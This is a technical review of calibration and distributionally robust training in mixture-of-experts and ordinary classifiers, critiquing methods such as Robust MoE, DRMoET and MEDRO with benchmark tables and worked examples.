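On the identity comments, Robust MoE cut the ECE by about two thirds, from 0.108 to 0.037, and Robust Filtered did nearly as well. These figures come from tens of thousands of examples, unlike those for ambiguous images, so chance has little influence on them. Error also fell over all comments, without the underconfidence seen on CIFAR-10H. It is unclear why the method didn't reduce accuracy here. One difference is that the backbone was pretrained on English text, and the tilt acted for only three epochs.

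Accuracy on the identity comments rose by 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is within the noise. In each of the eight groups, which range from 3,500 comments for smaller religions to 16,449 for women, ECE also fell and accuracy stayed about the same. The reweighting therefore made the model's confidence more reliable on these comments but hardly reduced its mistakes. A platform that removes every comment with a toxicity probability above 0.5 would see almost no difference. A platform that sends uncertain comments to human moderators would benefit, because the model's confidence would now be low for more of its mistakes. Raising accuracy on the worst group is a separate goal, and methods that use group labels target it directly.

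### Is the router to blame?

Routing does not seem to cause the miscalibration, because the single network, which has no router, is also overconfident on difficult data. The average-loss mixture's ECE is only slightly higher than the single network's on hard images (0.281 versus 0.276) and identity comments (0.108 versus 0.105), and it is lower on sketches.

Wong and colleagues' main evidence for the role of routing comes from MoCaE. Calibrating each expert separately lowered the ECE on hard images only from 0.281 to 0.262, and they attribute the remaining error to the way the mixture combines its experts. But temperature scaling of the average-loss mixture's final output also gave 0.262, and the two procedures never differ by more than 0.001 in the eight such comparisons across the three data sets. Temperature scaling also left most of the error in the single network, which has no experts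 to combine. MoCaE's failure therefore looks like the general failure of a temperature fitted on mostly easy data, and if the fitting stopped early, that probably affected MoCaE too.

This result also differs from what Roschewitz and colleagues found for ensembles under real shifts, where calibrating the members before averaging them worked better than calibrating the average. Their finding may not apply here, because the experts share a backbone and train together through the mixture's loss, while ensemble members train separately.

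The test with ambiguous images does not match the theory closely either. Proposition 4.1 assumes that a shift does not change the accuracy within each routing configuration. Selecting images on which people disagree lowers that accuracy, because the model is more likely to get these images wrong than others with the same configuration. Calibration would therefore be worse on the hard subset even if every configuration were perfectly calibrated over the full test set.

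A mixture can also be better calibrated than its alternatives. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a traffic scene. They trained one expert on motorway scenes and another on urban scenes, froze both, and trained a router to combine them. They then tested the mixtures on 1,421 scenes of a kind absent from training. On every measure of calibration error except the largest error in any one bin, the mixtures did better than an equal-weight average of the same two experts and a single network trained on both kinds of scene. The mixtures differed from the equal-weight average only in their weighting, so the weighting accounts for that improvement. However, the router's own uncertainty was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so it did not seem to detect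 the shift. The experts also specialised by design, unlike those of Wong and colleagues. Soft routing therefore need not harm calibration under shift, though it might in other mixtures.

The experiments don't test the tilted loss on a non-mixture network, although this would need less work than any of the mixtures. If that network's ECE on the 327 hard images also fell to about 0.07, the improvement would have nothing to do with routing.

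The nearest substitute is a comparison of ordinary networks on CivilComments in *Change is Hard* (2023), where robust training made calibration worse. ECE was 7.8% with average-loss training, 12.3% with Group DRO and 32.9% with CVaR. If ECE here refers to confidence in the top answer, the CVaR model must have been far too cautious, with a typical confidence not much above 50%. It was right 83.5% of the time, so it could have been overconfident by at most 16.5 points on average. CVaR and the exponential tilt both pull uncertain predictions towards 50%, so the two results may be less contradictory than they look, because a mild pull corrects overconfidence while a strong one overshoots. In both cases, stressing hard examples changed the calibration of a network that has no router.

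### Focal loss in ordinary networks

There is much more evidence of this kind for focal loss, which also gives hard examples more weight. In 2020, Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues reported in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that it can improve calibration in ordinary classifiers. They got their best results with γ = 5 when the predicted probability of the correct label was below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. In *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to how focal loss weights individual examples.

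In later tests, the benefit depended on the network and the data. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Mukhoti's version of the loss. The table gives the networks' ECE in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, focal | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
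| ResNet-50 | 3.00 | 3.98 | 7.18 | 4.51 |
| ResNet-110 | 3.04 | 4.44 | 7.29 | 4.57 |
| WideResNet | 1.99 | 5.74 | 5.40 | 6.22 |
| PreResNet-56 | 2.62 | 5.50 | 7.10 | 2.44 |

Focal loss helped the three networks with an initial error of about 7% and harmed the five with a smaller error. The fitted temperatures explain this. They lie between 1.0 and 1.4 for cross-entropy, so those predictions needed softening or no change, and between 0.7 and 0.9 for focal loss, so those needed sharpening. Temperatures below 1 imply underconfidence, although Zhou and colleagues describe the focal predictions as overconfident. An inverse focal loss, which favours easy examples, raised the ECE of all eight networks.

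Robust MoE showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10H. It improved calibration on the hard images, where the average-loss mixture was overconfident by 27 points, but worsened it over the whole test set, where that mixture was overconfident by only 6. Focal loss also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as one point, compared with 1.6 points for Robust MoE. None of the networks in the table has a router, so a loss that emphasizes hard examples is enough to produce this pattern.

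Other studies support this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), models trained with focal loss were worse calibrated than an uncorrected baseline on one version of CIFAR-100, and the effect of focal loss varied with the architecture. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new camera locations. They found that methods that improve calibration under shift often worsen it on familiar data, and that special training losses are unnecessary when engineers calibrate the finished model well. Calibration was most effective when they added a few unrelated images to the calibration data. If this also holds for mixture-of-experts models, better calibration after training might achieve much of what the tilted loss does without lowering accuracy as that loss does.

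### What should calibration mean when people disagree?

A good probability is not obvious for the 327 hard images. Wong and colleagues count each prediction as right or wrong against one label per image. If 60% of people see a cat and 40% see a dog, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 matches human opinion exactly. Over many such images labelled "cat", the model is always right but its confidence is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4.

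Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built an oracle that outputs the exact share of votes for each answer. Measured against the majority answer, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had 0.14. A model can thus improve its ECE on such data even as its predictions move further from the human votes.

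The same would happen on CIFAR-10H. By definition, the top label of every hard image has less than 70% of the votes. If the most popular label is always used for scoring, an oracle would therefore have an ECE above 0.30, which is worse than the average-loss mixture's 0.281. The oracle's error would come from underconfidence, while the mixture is overconfident.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted distribution with the distribution of human votes for each input. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the mean distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that closely matched the human votes.

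An alternative keeps ECE but scores each prediction against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. This version compares the model's confidence with how often a random annotator would agree with its top answer. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use it in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* and average over 100 random draws.

By that standard, Robust MoE is still overconfident on the hard images. Its top answer is right on 61% of them. Fewer than 70% of people agree with it when it is right, and at most half do when it is wrong, again assuming that the recorded label is the most popular. Average agreement is therefore below 0.61 × 0.70 + 0.39 × 0.50 = 0.62, and probably well below, since a wrong answer seldom has half the votes. Its mean confidence is 0.63. For the average-loss mixture, the same limit is 0.63 and the mean confidence is 0.91, so Robust MoE is still the better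 of the two. Its confidence also falls as human agreement falls, while the baselines' confidence stays near 0.9. But the near-perfect match between Robust MoE's confidence and accuracy depends on scoring against a single label.

A model's stated confidence does not necessarily match human doubt in this way. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the confidence of six models with the spread of five human politeness ratings on each of 498 requests. The correlation never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value.

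The choice of label affects temperature fitting as well as scoring. When the fit uses only the majority label, an ambiguous image always has the same answer, and the loss keeps falling as confidence in that answer approaches 1. With the full vote shares, the loss is smallest when the confidence in each class equals its share of the votes. Tao and colleagues show that majority labels therefore lead to a temperature that is too low. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to vote shares instead of majority labels raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 and lowered the ECE against random annotators from 4.29% to 1.51%. Fitting to one randomly drawn human label per image worked as well as using all 50 or so. A more flexible correction fitted to the majority labels did slightly worse than plain temperature scaling, so the problem was the labels rather than the method.

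Tao and colleagues also built a method for data without individual votes. It mixes each majority label with a small, equal probability for every class, and sets the amount of mixing from the model's average uncertainty. On the ResNet-50 this gave an ECE of 1.57%, almost as good as using the votes. The method would suit Wong and colleagues' experiments, because their validation images come from the CIFAR-10 training set and have no human vote shares. It would probably sharpen Robust MoE's predictions less than the ordinary fit did, and so do less damage on the ambiguous images.

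All these corrections leave the trained network unchanged and need no experts or router. On a task that rates the severity of cyberbullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that a 12-parameter correction, fitted to annotators' votes after training, achieves most of the agreement with human opinion that training on the votes achieves. For ambiguous inputs, collecting a few more human labels for the calibration data could therefore be cheaper than worst-case training and lower accuracy less. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same mixture-of-experts model.

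## Can the experts themselves be the groups that training protects?

Group DRO needs someone to define the groups, which is hardly feasible for the billions of tokens in a language model's training data. But an MoE's router already divides the data among the experts, so two teams have treated the experts as the groups. Training then puts extra weight on the experts with the highest loss.

### Worst-expert training in a small mixture

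Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, applied the idea to models that predict a number. They were concerned with vulnerable groups that nobody has named in advance, such as people with an unusual combination of sex, race and income. Their router sees these sensitive attributes, while the experts see only the other features. Training minimises

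(1 − α) · (average loss) + α · (loss of the worst expert).

An expert's loss here is calculated over the examples on which its routing weight exceeds 0.1. It is the mean of the mixture's squared errors on those examples, each multiplied by that weight. Liu and colleagues found that an α between 0.05 and 0.1 gave a good balance. They tested the models on demographic groups that they had not used as labels in training, and report better worst-group performance with competitive overall accuracy on three real data sets.

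This approach protects a subgroup only if the router sends its members to the same expert. That is plausible when the router's input includes the attributes that define the subgroup, but less so in a language model, where the router processes one token at a time. In the open *FLAME-MoE* models (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025), experts increasingly specialised in distinct sets of tokens, and routing settled early in training. But a set of tokens is not a subgroup of speakers or topics. Text in a rare dialect may pass through every expert, so a low loss for the worst expert does not guarantee a low loss on that dialect.

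Teng and colleagues instead want every expert to be competent enough that an occasional routing error does little damage. They presented their method, DRMoET, at NeurIPS 2026.

### How DRMoET works

At each training step, DRMoET performs five operations in every MoE layer:

1. It gives each chosen expert credit for a token: c = p · ‖h‖, where p is the expert's routing probability among the chosen experts and ‖h‖ is the length of its output vector.
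2. It computes an attributed loss for each expert by multiplying each token's loss by the expert's credit, adding up the products, and dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch.
3. It updates a running average of each expert's attributed loss, ℓ̂ ← βℓ̂ + (1 − β)ℓ, starting from zero. With the default β = 0.999, this average covers roughly the last thousand steps.
4. It updates the weights on the experts by μ ← softmax(μ + ηℓ̂), starting from equal weights.
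5. It multiplies each expert's attributed loss by its weight and adds up the results over all experts and layers. This sum is the DRMoET loss.

The program treats the credits and weights as constants when it computes gradients, so it avoids the negative weights that can arise in Robust MoE. The extra computation is small because the forward pass has already produced the outputs and probabilities, and Teng and colleagues measured no slowdown.

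The product in the first operation measures how much an expert contributes to the layer's output. The length of an expert's output may also indicate how well the expert suits the token. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) describes a design that relies on this idea by selecting the experts with the largest internal activations. However, *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that although the chosen experts usually had the longest outputs in Mixtral, the link was weaker in a DeepSeek model and absent in Grok.

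It is unclear whether the DRMoET loss replaces the ordinary training loss or is added to it. The pseudocode computes gradients from the DRMoET loss alone, which suggests replacement. But the accompanying text mentions a "DRO term" whose scaling preserves the relative weight of the "standard task" term, which suggests that the ordinary loss remains. Keeping the ordinary loss would dilute any reweighting.

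### What counts as a bad expert

An expert's attributed loss differs from its average loss on its own tokens because the second operation divides by all the tokens in the batch. The attributed loss therefore rises with the expert's traffic and the length of its outputs, as well as the difficulty of its tokens.

This invented example has one layer, four experts and two tokens, each of which goes to two experts. The first token has a loss of 2 and goes to expert A with probability 0.7 and to B with 0.3. The second has a loss of 4 and goes to C with probability 0.6 and to A with 0.4. A's outputs have length 10, while B's and C's have length 5. The last two columns assume that the running averages equal these attributed losses and that η = 0.001. The final column uses multiplicative weights, the rule from Group DRO, for comparison.

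| Expert | Average loss on its tokens | Attributed loss | DRMoET weight after one update | Multiplicative weight after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 0.252 | 0.53 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 0.249 | 0.14 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.22 |
| D | none | 0 | 0.249 | 0.12 |

Expert C has the highest average loss, but A gets the most weight because it handles both tokens and has longer outputs. D handles no tokens and gets the least weight, even though the method is meant to help experts that rarely train. Load balancing reduces the effect of how many tokens an expert handles, but not the effect of output length.

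An expert's weight also does not act on that expert alone. Rearranging the DRMoET loss gives

(1/N) Σ_j w_j ℓ_j, with w_j = Σ μ · p · ‖h‖,

where N is the number of tokens, ℓ_j is the loss on token j, and the second sum runs over the experts chosen for that token in all layers. DRMoET is therefore a way of weighting tokens. A token with a large w_j has more influence on every part of the network that processed it. An expert that the router did not choose for the token still learns nothing from it.

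In the example, the easier token's w_j is 2.13 and the harder one's is 1.75 with equal expert weights, and these rise to 2.14 and 1.76 after the update. The easier token counts for more because its main expert has longer output vectors, and the worst-case weights barely change that. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* reports that expert outputs also grew longer in deeper layers of Mixtral and the DeepSeek model. If the same happens here, the deeper layers largely determine the token weights.

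### Benchmark results

Teng and colleagues trained language models from scratch at two sizes. The smaller has 746 million parameters, 290 million of them active per token, and was trained on 33.5 billion tokens. The larger has 10.3 billion parameters, 1.7 billion of them active, and was trained on 67 billion tokens. The baseline follows Kang and colleagues, who add a load-balancing loss and a penalty on large router scores to the ordinary loss. A third method balances the load with biases instead of the balancing loss. The table gives averages over seven tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading.

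| Method | 746M parameters | 10.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5403 | 0.6625 |
| Bias balancing, best setting | 0.5084 | 0.6431 |
| DRMoET, η = 0.1 | 0.5493 | – |
| DRMoET, η = 0.01 | 0.5444 | 0.6767 |
| DRMoET, η = 0.001 | 0.5523 | 0.6716 |
| DRMoET, η = 0.0001 | 0.5491 | – |

The best DRMoET runs beat the baseline by 1.2 points at the smaller size and 1.4 points at the larger. These gains are somewhat overstated because the best η was chosen on the same tests. Averaged over all settings, the gains are 0.85 and 1.2 points.

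Two of the seven tests carry little information for the smaller models. On ARC-Challenge, whose science questions mostly have four options, these models scored between 0.22 and 0.24, slightly worse than guessing. On WinoGrande, which has two options, they scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The larger models did better than chance on both, and about 90% of their total gain came from these two tests and the easier ARC set. They gained only 0.3 points on HellaSwag and lost slightly on SciQ and ReCoRD.

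Teng and colleagues report no repeated runs. The conference's checklist asks for error bars, and they answered that DRMoET beat the baseline at every hyperparameter setting they tried. But every comparison at a given size uses the same baseline run, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would make all the settings look good.

Results from runs of this size vary considerably. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that changing only the random starting values or the data order could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that ARC-Challenge accuracy spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a single run. HellaSwag scores were much steadier, but they also differed less between models.

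Averaging seven tests reduces this noise. If each score had a standard deviation of one point and the errors were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Gains of 1.2 and 1.4 points would then be larger than chance usually produces, but the true noise in these runs is unknown.

### The weights barely move

Even if the gains are real, worst-case weighting probably did not cause them. DRMoET's update adds the old weights inside the softmax, whereas multiplicative weights adds their logarithms, so DRMoET's weights do not build up over many steps. The old weights all lie between 0 and 1, so they have little influence on the new ones. In the four-expert example, repeating the update with the same losses makes A's weight level off at about 0.253. Multiplicative weights would bring it above 0.999 after a thousand updates.

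Teng and colleagues note that their rule differs from the multiplicative rule. They prove that it solves a different problem, in which the adversary is penalized for unequal weights, much as it is under the exponential tilt. They do not discuss how little the weights change when η is small.

When the weights are nearly equal, an expert whose attributed loss exceeds the layer's average by d gets a weight that is above average by a fraction of about η · d. With η = 0.001, an excess loss of 1 raises its weight by about 0.1%. One of 32 experts would get twice the weight of the others only if its attributed loss exceeded theirs by about 660.

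Differences that large are unlikely. The attributed losses in a layer add up to roughly the average token loss times the typical length of an expert's output vector. According to Kang and colleagues, the output vectors in a model of the smaller size have 1,024 components. If a typical component is about 1, the length is 32. With a token loss of 3, the attributed losses add up to about 100, or 3 per expert. An expert with twice the average attributed loss would get only 0.3% extra weight. Its weight would double only if output vectors were about 7,000 long. The same calculation for the larger model, with 64 experts, 2,048 components and η = 0.01, gives about 2% extra weight. Teng and colleagues report neither the weights nor the output lengths, so very long outputs remain possible.

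Their theory allows the weights to stay this close to equal. They bound the gap between their objective and the true worst-expert objective by log(E)/η per layer, where E is the number of experts. With 32 experts and η = 0.001, the bound is about 3,466. If the attributed losses in a layer add up to only about 100, the bound is uninformative, because even equal weights would give an objective much closer than that to the worst case.

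The average benchmark score also showed no clear trend with η, varying by at most 0.8 points across a thousandfold change. At η = 0.0001, the weights should be ten times closer to equal than at η = 0.001, yet most of the gain remained.

### What the ablations leave unexplained

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Teng and colleagues ran several on the smaller model and averaged the results over five tests, leaving out ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. The table includes the two other settings of η, with averages calculated from their individual test scores.

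| Credit | η | β | Five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 0.6096 |
| Routing probability only | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.6107 |
| Routing probability only | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.6138 |
| Probability × output length | 0.001 | 1 | 0.6139 |
| Probability × output length | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.6152 |
| Probability × output length | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.6196 |
| Probability × output length | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.6217 |
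| Probability × output length | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.6263 |
| Probability × output length | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.6179 |
| Probability × output length | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.6181 |

Setting β = 1 turns off the adversary. The running average of the losses starts at zero and gives new losses no weight, so it stays at zero and the expert weights stay equal. The run with this setting still beat the baseline by 0.4 points, and the full method gained another 1.2 points.

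If outputs have ordinary lengths, that second gain must be mostly chance rather than an effect of worst-case weighting. The weights in the full method would also be equal to within a fraction of a percent, so the two runs would have had almost the same objective. The run with η = 0.0001, whose weights are even closer to equal, also beat the β = 1 run by 0.8 points.

Analyzing the two runs that use only routing probabilities requires no assumption about output lengths. The probabilities for each token add up to one, so the attributed losses in a layer add up to the average token loss, which is about 3 late in training. In the run with η = 0.001, no two expert weights can therefore differ by more than about 0.3%, and every token gets nearly the same total weight. Apart from a constant factor, this is ordinary average-loss training, yet the run also beat the baseline by 0.4 points.

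Without repeated runs, these near-duplicates give only a rough idea of the noise. The five runs that use output length with η of 0.001 or less have a mean of 0.6193 and a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The baseline and the two probability-only runs have a mean of 0.6114, which is 0.8 points lower, or a little over two standard errors. Giving more weight to tokens with longer expert outputs may therefore help, with or without an adversary. However, the runs were grouped this way after the results were known, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

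If longer outputs do indicate a better match between expert and token, the method would mainly emphasise tokens that are already well matched to their experts, which is almost the opposite of its stated purpose.

Load balancing is another possible explanation. The optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect, but multiplying only the prediction loss changes the relative weight of the balancing loss. If the DRMoET loss replaces the ordinary one, equal expert weights multiply the prediction loss by about the number of MoE layers times the typical output length, divided by the number of experts. With 8 layers, 32 experts and a length of 32, that factor is 8, which is like dividing the balancing coefficient by 8.

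The measured expert use fits this explanation. Teng and colleagues report that experts were used more unevenly under DRMoET than under the baseline at nine of ten points in training, typically by less than one percentage point. The exception was a brief spike in the baseline's unevenness. They interpret the pattern as exploration followed by specialisation, but weaker balancing would produce it too.

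The strength of balancing could plausibly affect the scores. Kang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, while Teng and colleagues used 0.001 for all their runs. DRMoET's seven-test average was 0.5523 with the balancing loss and 0.5448 without it, compared with 0.5403 for the baseline with balancing. They did not train the baseline without balancing, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot isolate DRMoET's effect in that setting. Baseline runs with several balancing coefficients would test this explanation, and repeated runs with β = 1 would show whether the adversary contributes anything.

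The method also helped less when 12 experts handled each token instead of 6, raising the five-test average from 0.6188 to 0.6252. Teng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to each routing choice mattering less. The gain of 0.6 points is also close to the noise estimated above.

### Are the experts more even?

Teng and colleagues also compared the experts' losses directly, using the best DRMoET model of the smaller size and its baseline.

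| Measure | Baseline | DRMoET | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expert's loss | 2.693 | 2.638 | −2.0% |
| Best expert's loss | 2.115 | 2.072 | −2.0% |
| Mean loss | 2.371 | 2.370 | −0.05% |
| Standard deviation across experts | 0.152 | 0.139 | −8.6% |

The worst expert improved by 0.055 and the best by 0.043, so the range between them hardly narrowed. The standard deviation fell more clearly, by 8.6%, but a fall of that size between one pair of models is weak evidence. If the roughly 250 experts in a model had independent, normally distributed losses, the standard deviations of two identically trained models would typically differ by about 6%.

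In the baseline, the busiest third of experts had the highest loss, 3.176, and the least busy third had the lowest, 3.072. This raises a question about the motivation for the method, because if neglect made experts incompetent, the least busy would be expected to have the highest loss. However, the busiest experts may receive harder tokens. DRMoET improved the middle group by 0.7% and the least busy by 0.4%, but made the busiest 0.4% worse. It is hard to attribute this pattern to the expert weights, because the attributed loss tends to favour busy experts.

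On 4.2 million tokens of text from six benchmark families not used in training, DRMoET made the expert losses slightly more even, reducing their range by 7.0% and their standard deviation by 2.1%. The mean loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157, so the model did not predict this text any better.

The experts seem to have become more specialised even as their losses became more even. This was not guaranteed, because experts that all do the same thing also have similar losses. The statistical association between experts and subject areas rose by 12.9%, and each expert's advantage in its preferred area rose by 30.2%. Teng and colleagues give only these relative changes, so even the 30.2% rise could be very small in absolute terms.

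### Forced misrouting

The most direct test of the method's purpose replaces each token's chosen experts with those in the middle of the router's ranking.

| Model | Normal loss | Loss with forced misrouting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| DRMoET | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

The increase in loss under misrouting was 4.3% smaller with DRMoET, but neither model would be usable in that state, so the difference has no practical value by itself. A loss of 3.18 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 24. Under misrouting, this fell to about 1 in 1,400 for the baseline and 1 in 1,200 for DRMoET.

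The test is also far harsher than the errors that motivate the method. For a given token in a layer of 32 experts, the middle experts rank well below the ones the router would use and have had little training on such tokens, although Teng and colleagues describe them as plausible but not optimal choices. DRMoET does not give them more training on those tokens, because only the chosen experts learn from a token. Replacing one chosen expert with the next in the ranking would be closer to an ordinary routing error, and the chosen experts' competence would matter more.

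### A worst case over data instead of experts

In the preprint *Distributionally-Robust Gradient Routing*, the adversary still acts on the data, but the method also changes the router. The adversary may choose any data distribution within a fixed divergence of the training distribution, as in the chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues. The method trains the model's parameters and a sparse routing policy together to minimise the worst-case loss, subject to limits on compute per token and per batch. It also penalises heavy gradient traffic, which matters when the experts are on different machines.

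Because the adversary does not depend on the experts, a busy expert or one with long outputs is not automatically treated as weak. Training the router for the worst case could also prevent some routing errors, whereas DRMoET is meant only to reduce the harm they do. The abstract reports substantially lower worst-case error on synthetic and realistic data from several domains, but it gives no figures, so the size of the benefit and of any loss in average accuracy is unclear.

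## What do known subgroups add?

Treating the experts as groups needs no labels, but it protects a subgroup only if the router keeps that subgroup's members together. When the training data include group labels, engineers can weight the groups directly, give each group its own classifier, or give the router each input's group label. On eight benchmark data sets, methods that use group labels in training raise mean worst-group accuracy from about 58% to between 67% and 70%. Methods that train using only the losses stay near 60%, and even that result depends on group labels for tuning. Separate classifiers or routers add only a point or two to the gain from group labels.

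### One classifier per group

Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), extended Group DRO to several classifiers. In their method, MEDRO, a shared network extracts features from the input, and each of the m training groups has its own classifier, called a head. Write R_ij for the mean loss of head i on data from group j. With two groups, training minimises

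R_11 + R_22 + γ max(R_11, R_12, R_21, R_22).

The first two terms keep each head performing well on its own group. The last term, weighted by γ, is the worst case over all head-group pairs, of which there are m² in general.

Suppose head 1 has a loss of 0.2 on group 1 and 1.5 on group 2, while head 2 has a loss of 0.9 on group 1 and 0.3 on group 2. With γ = 1, the objective is 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 2.0. Each head does well on its own group, but the adversary selects head 1's loss on group 2, so training makes head 1 safer to use on the wrong group. In practice, the program keeps a running weight for each head-group pair and updates it with the multiplicative rule from Group DRO.

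A new input's group is unknown, so MEDRO predicts either by averaging the class scores of all the heads or by weighting them with a learned gate, which computes softmax weights from the shared features. With the gate, MEDRO is a soft-routed mixture of experts, except that it averages scores instead of probabilities. Jeong and colleagues train the gate after the heads, on held-out data with group labels.

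Plain averaging has a theoretical advantage over a gate. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores is never more than the average of the heads' losses. The averaged model's loss on any group therefore can't exceed the largest R_ij, which the adversarial training pushes down. This bound doesn't hold for a gate, which could pick the worst head for each input even if every head has a low mean loss.

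It is less clear what the heads specialise in. Waterbirds, one of the main tests, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Jeong and colleagues illustrate MEDRO with one head for land and one for water, but their set-up lists four groups, defined by bird and background together. If they used all four, each group contained only one kind of bird, and a head could satisfy its own-group term by always giving the same answer. Only the terms that pair a head with another group would then train it to tell the birds apart.

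### Results with and without several heads

The first comparison used Waterbirds and the blond-hair task on CelebA, in which blond men are the rare group. The figures are means over five runs, and ± gives the standard deviation.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 39.2% ± 2.1 | 95.9% | 23.5% ± 3.8 | 95.5% |
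| Group DRO | 85.7% ± 2.2 | 93.7% | 84.1% ± 2.4 | 96.1% |
| MEDRO | 89.4% ± 1.2 | 92.2% | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 94.2% |

MEDRO's gain of 3.7 points on CelebA is about three standard errors, but its gain of 2.2 points on Waterbirds could be due to chance. The comparison also somewhat favoured MEDRO, because Jeong and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 from a sensitivity analysis on these same two data sets, while Group DRO kept its original settings.

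Their larger comparison covers eight data sets from SubpopBench, the benchmark that *Change is Hard* introduced. For each method, they searched 16 random settings and reported results over three runs.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | 67.4% |
| Group DRO with several heads | 67.8% |
| Fixed weights, inverse to group size | 68.7% |
| LISA | 69.3% |
| MEDRO, heads averaged | 69.5% |
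| MEDRO with a gate | 70.0% |

The second row is a control with as many heads as MEDRO, averaged in the same way, but every head trains on the ordinary Group DRO objective and differs from the others only in its random starting values. Using several heads raised the mean by only 0.4 points. MEDRO raised it by another 1.7 points and beat the control on all eight data sets, by between 0.2 points on CelebA and 3.8 on Living17, a set of animal photographs. The standard error of the mean difference is about 0.4 points, so variation between runs doesn't explain the 1.7-point gap. On CelebA, however, using several heads accounts for most of MEDRO's gain over tuned Group DRO, which scores 89.0%, compared with 90.2% for the control and 90.4% for MEDRO.

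Jeong and colleagues credit the 1.7-point gain to the m² pairs, but equal weighting of the groups could account for much of it. Unlike the control, MEDRO also gives every group equal weight in training the shared features, however small the group, through its own-group terms. A single classifier trained with fixed weights that do the same already scores 68.7% without an adversary.

In one experiment on Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.9%, about the level of Group DRO, as a penalty for differences between the heads increased, even though the own-group terms remained. Distinct heads may therefore matter on that data set. Training a single classifier on equal group weights plus the Group DRO term, across all eight data sets, would show how general this is.

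LISA is a strong alternative to MEDRO because it needs neither several heads nor a router. It trains one classifier on blends of training examples, selected by group and class so that the group predicts the class less well. LISA's mean is within one standard error of MEDRO's mean without the gate. It scores 88.7% on Waterbirds, almost five points higher than MEDRO, but about four points lower on CelebA. With the gate, MEDRO's mean is 0.7 points higher than LISA's, or roughly two standard errors, but the gate requires another round of training on group-labelled data. MEDRO's results with and without the gate are identical on two of the eight data sets, including the standard deviations, which suggests that no gate was used there.

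MEDRO also did well on some domain shifts. On Camelyon17, which tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training, MEDRO scored 87.8%, against 84.2% for average-loss training. Both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet; without that pretraining, average-loss training scored 70.8%. Group DRO's score of 68.4% comes from earlier work and probably lacks the pretraining, which makes comparing it with MEDRO's score misleading. The 3.6-point gain over average-loss training is a fairer estimate of MEDRO's advantage. On iWildCam, which tests whether a model can identify animals at new camera locations, MEDRO scored 31.5, barely above the 31.0 of average-loss training.

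### Can high loss stand in for group labels?

Group labels are expensive, and Delzer and Bender found that all but one of the correction methods they compared require them. CVaR, focal loss and JTT don't use group labels in training. JTT ("just train twice") briefly trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

The table gives mean worst-group accuracy on the same eight data sets in two settings. The first column comes from Jeong and colleagues, who had group labels for both training and model selection. The second averages the results that *Change is Hard* reports with no group labels for either. In that setting, methods that need groups treat each class as a group.

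| Method | With group labels | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 57.6% | 55.4% |
| Focal loss | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| CVaR | 59.9% | 54.5% |
| JTT | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| LISA | 69.3% | 55.5% |
| Group DRO | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Fixed weights, inverse to group size | 68.7% | 59.3% |

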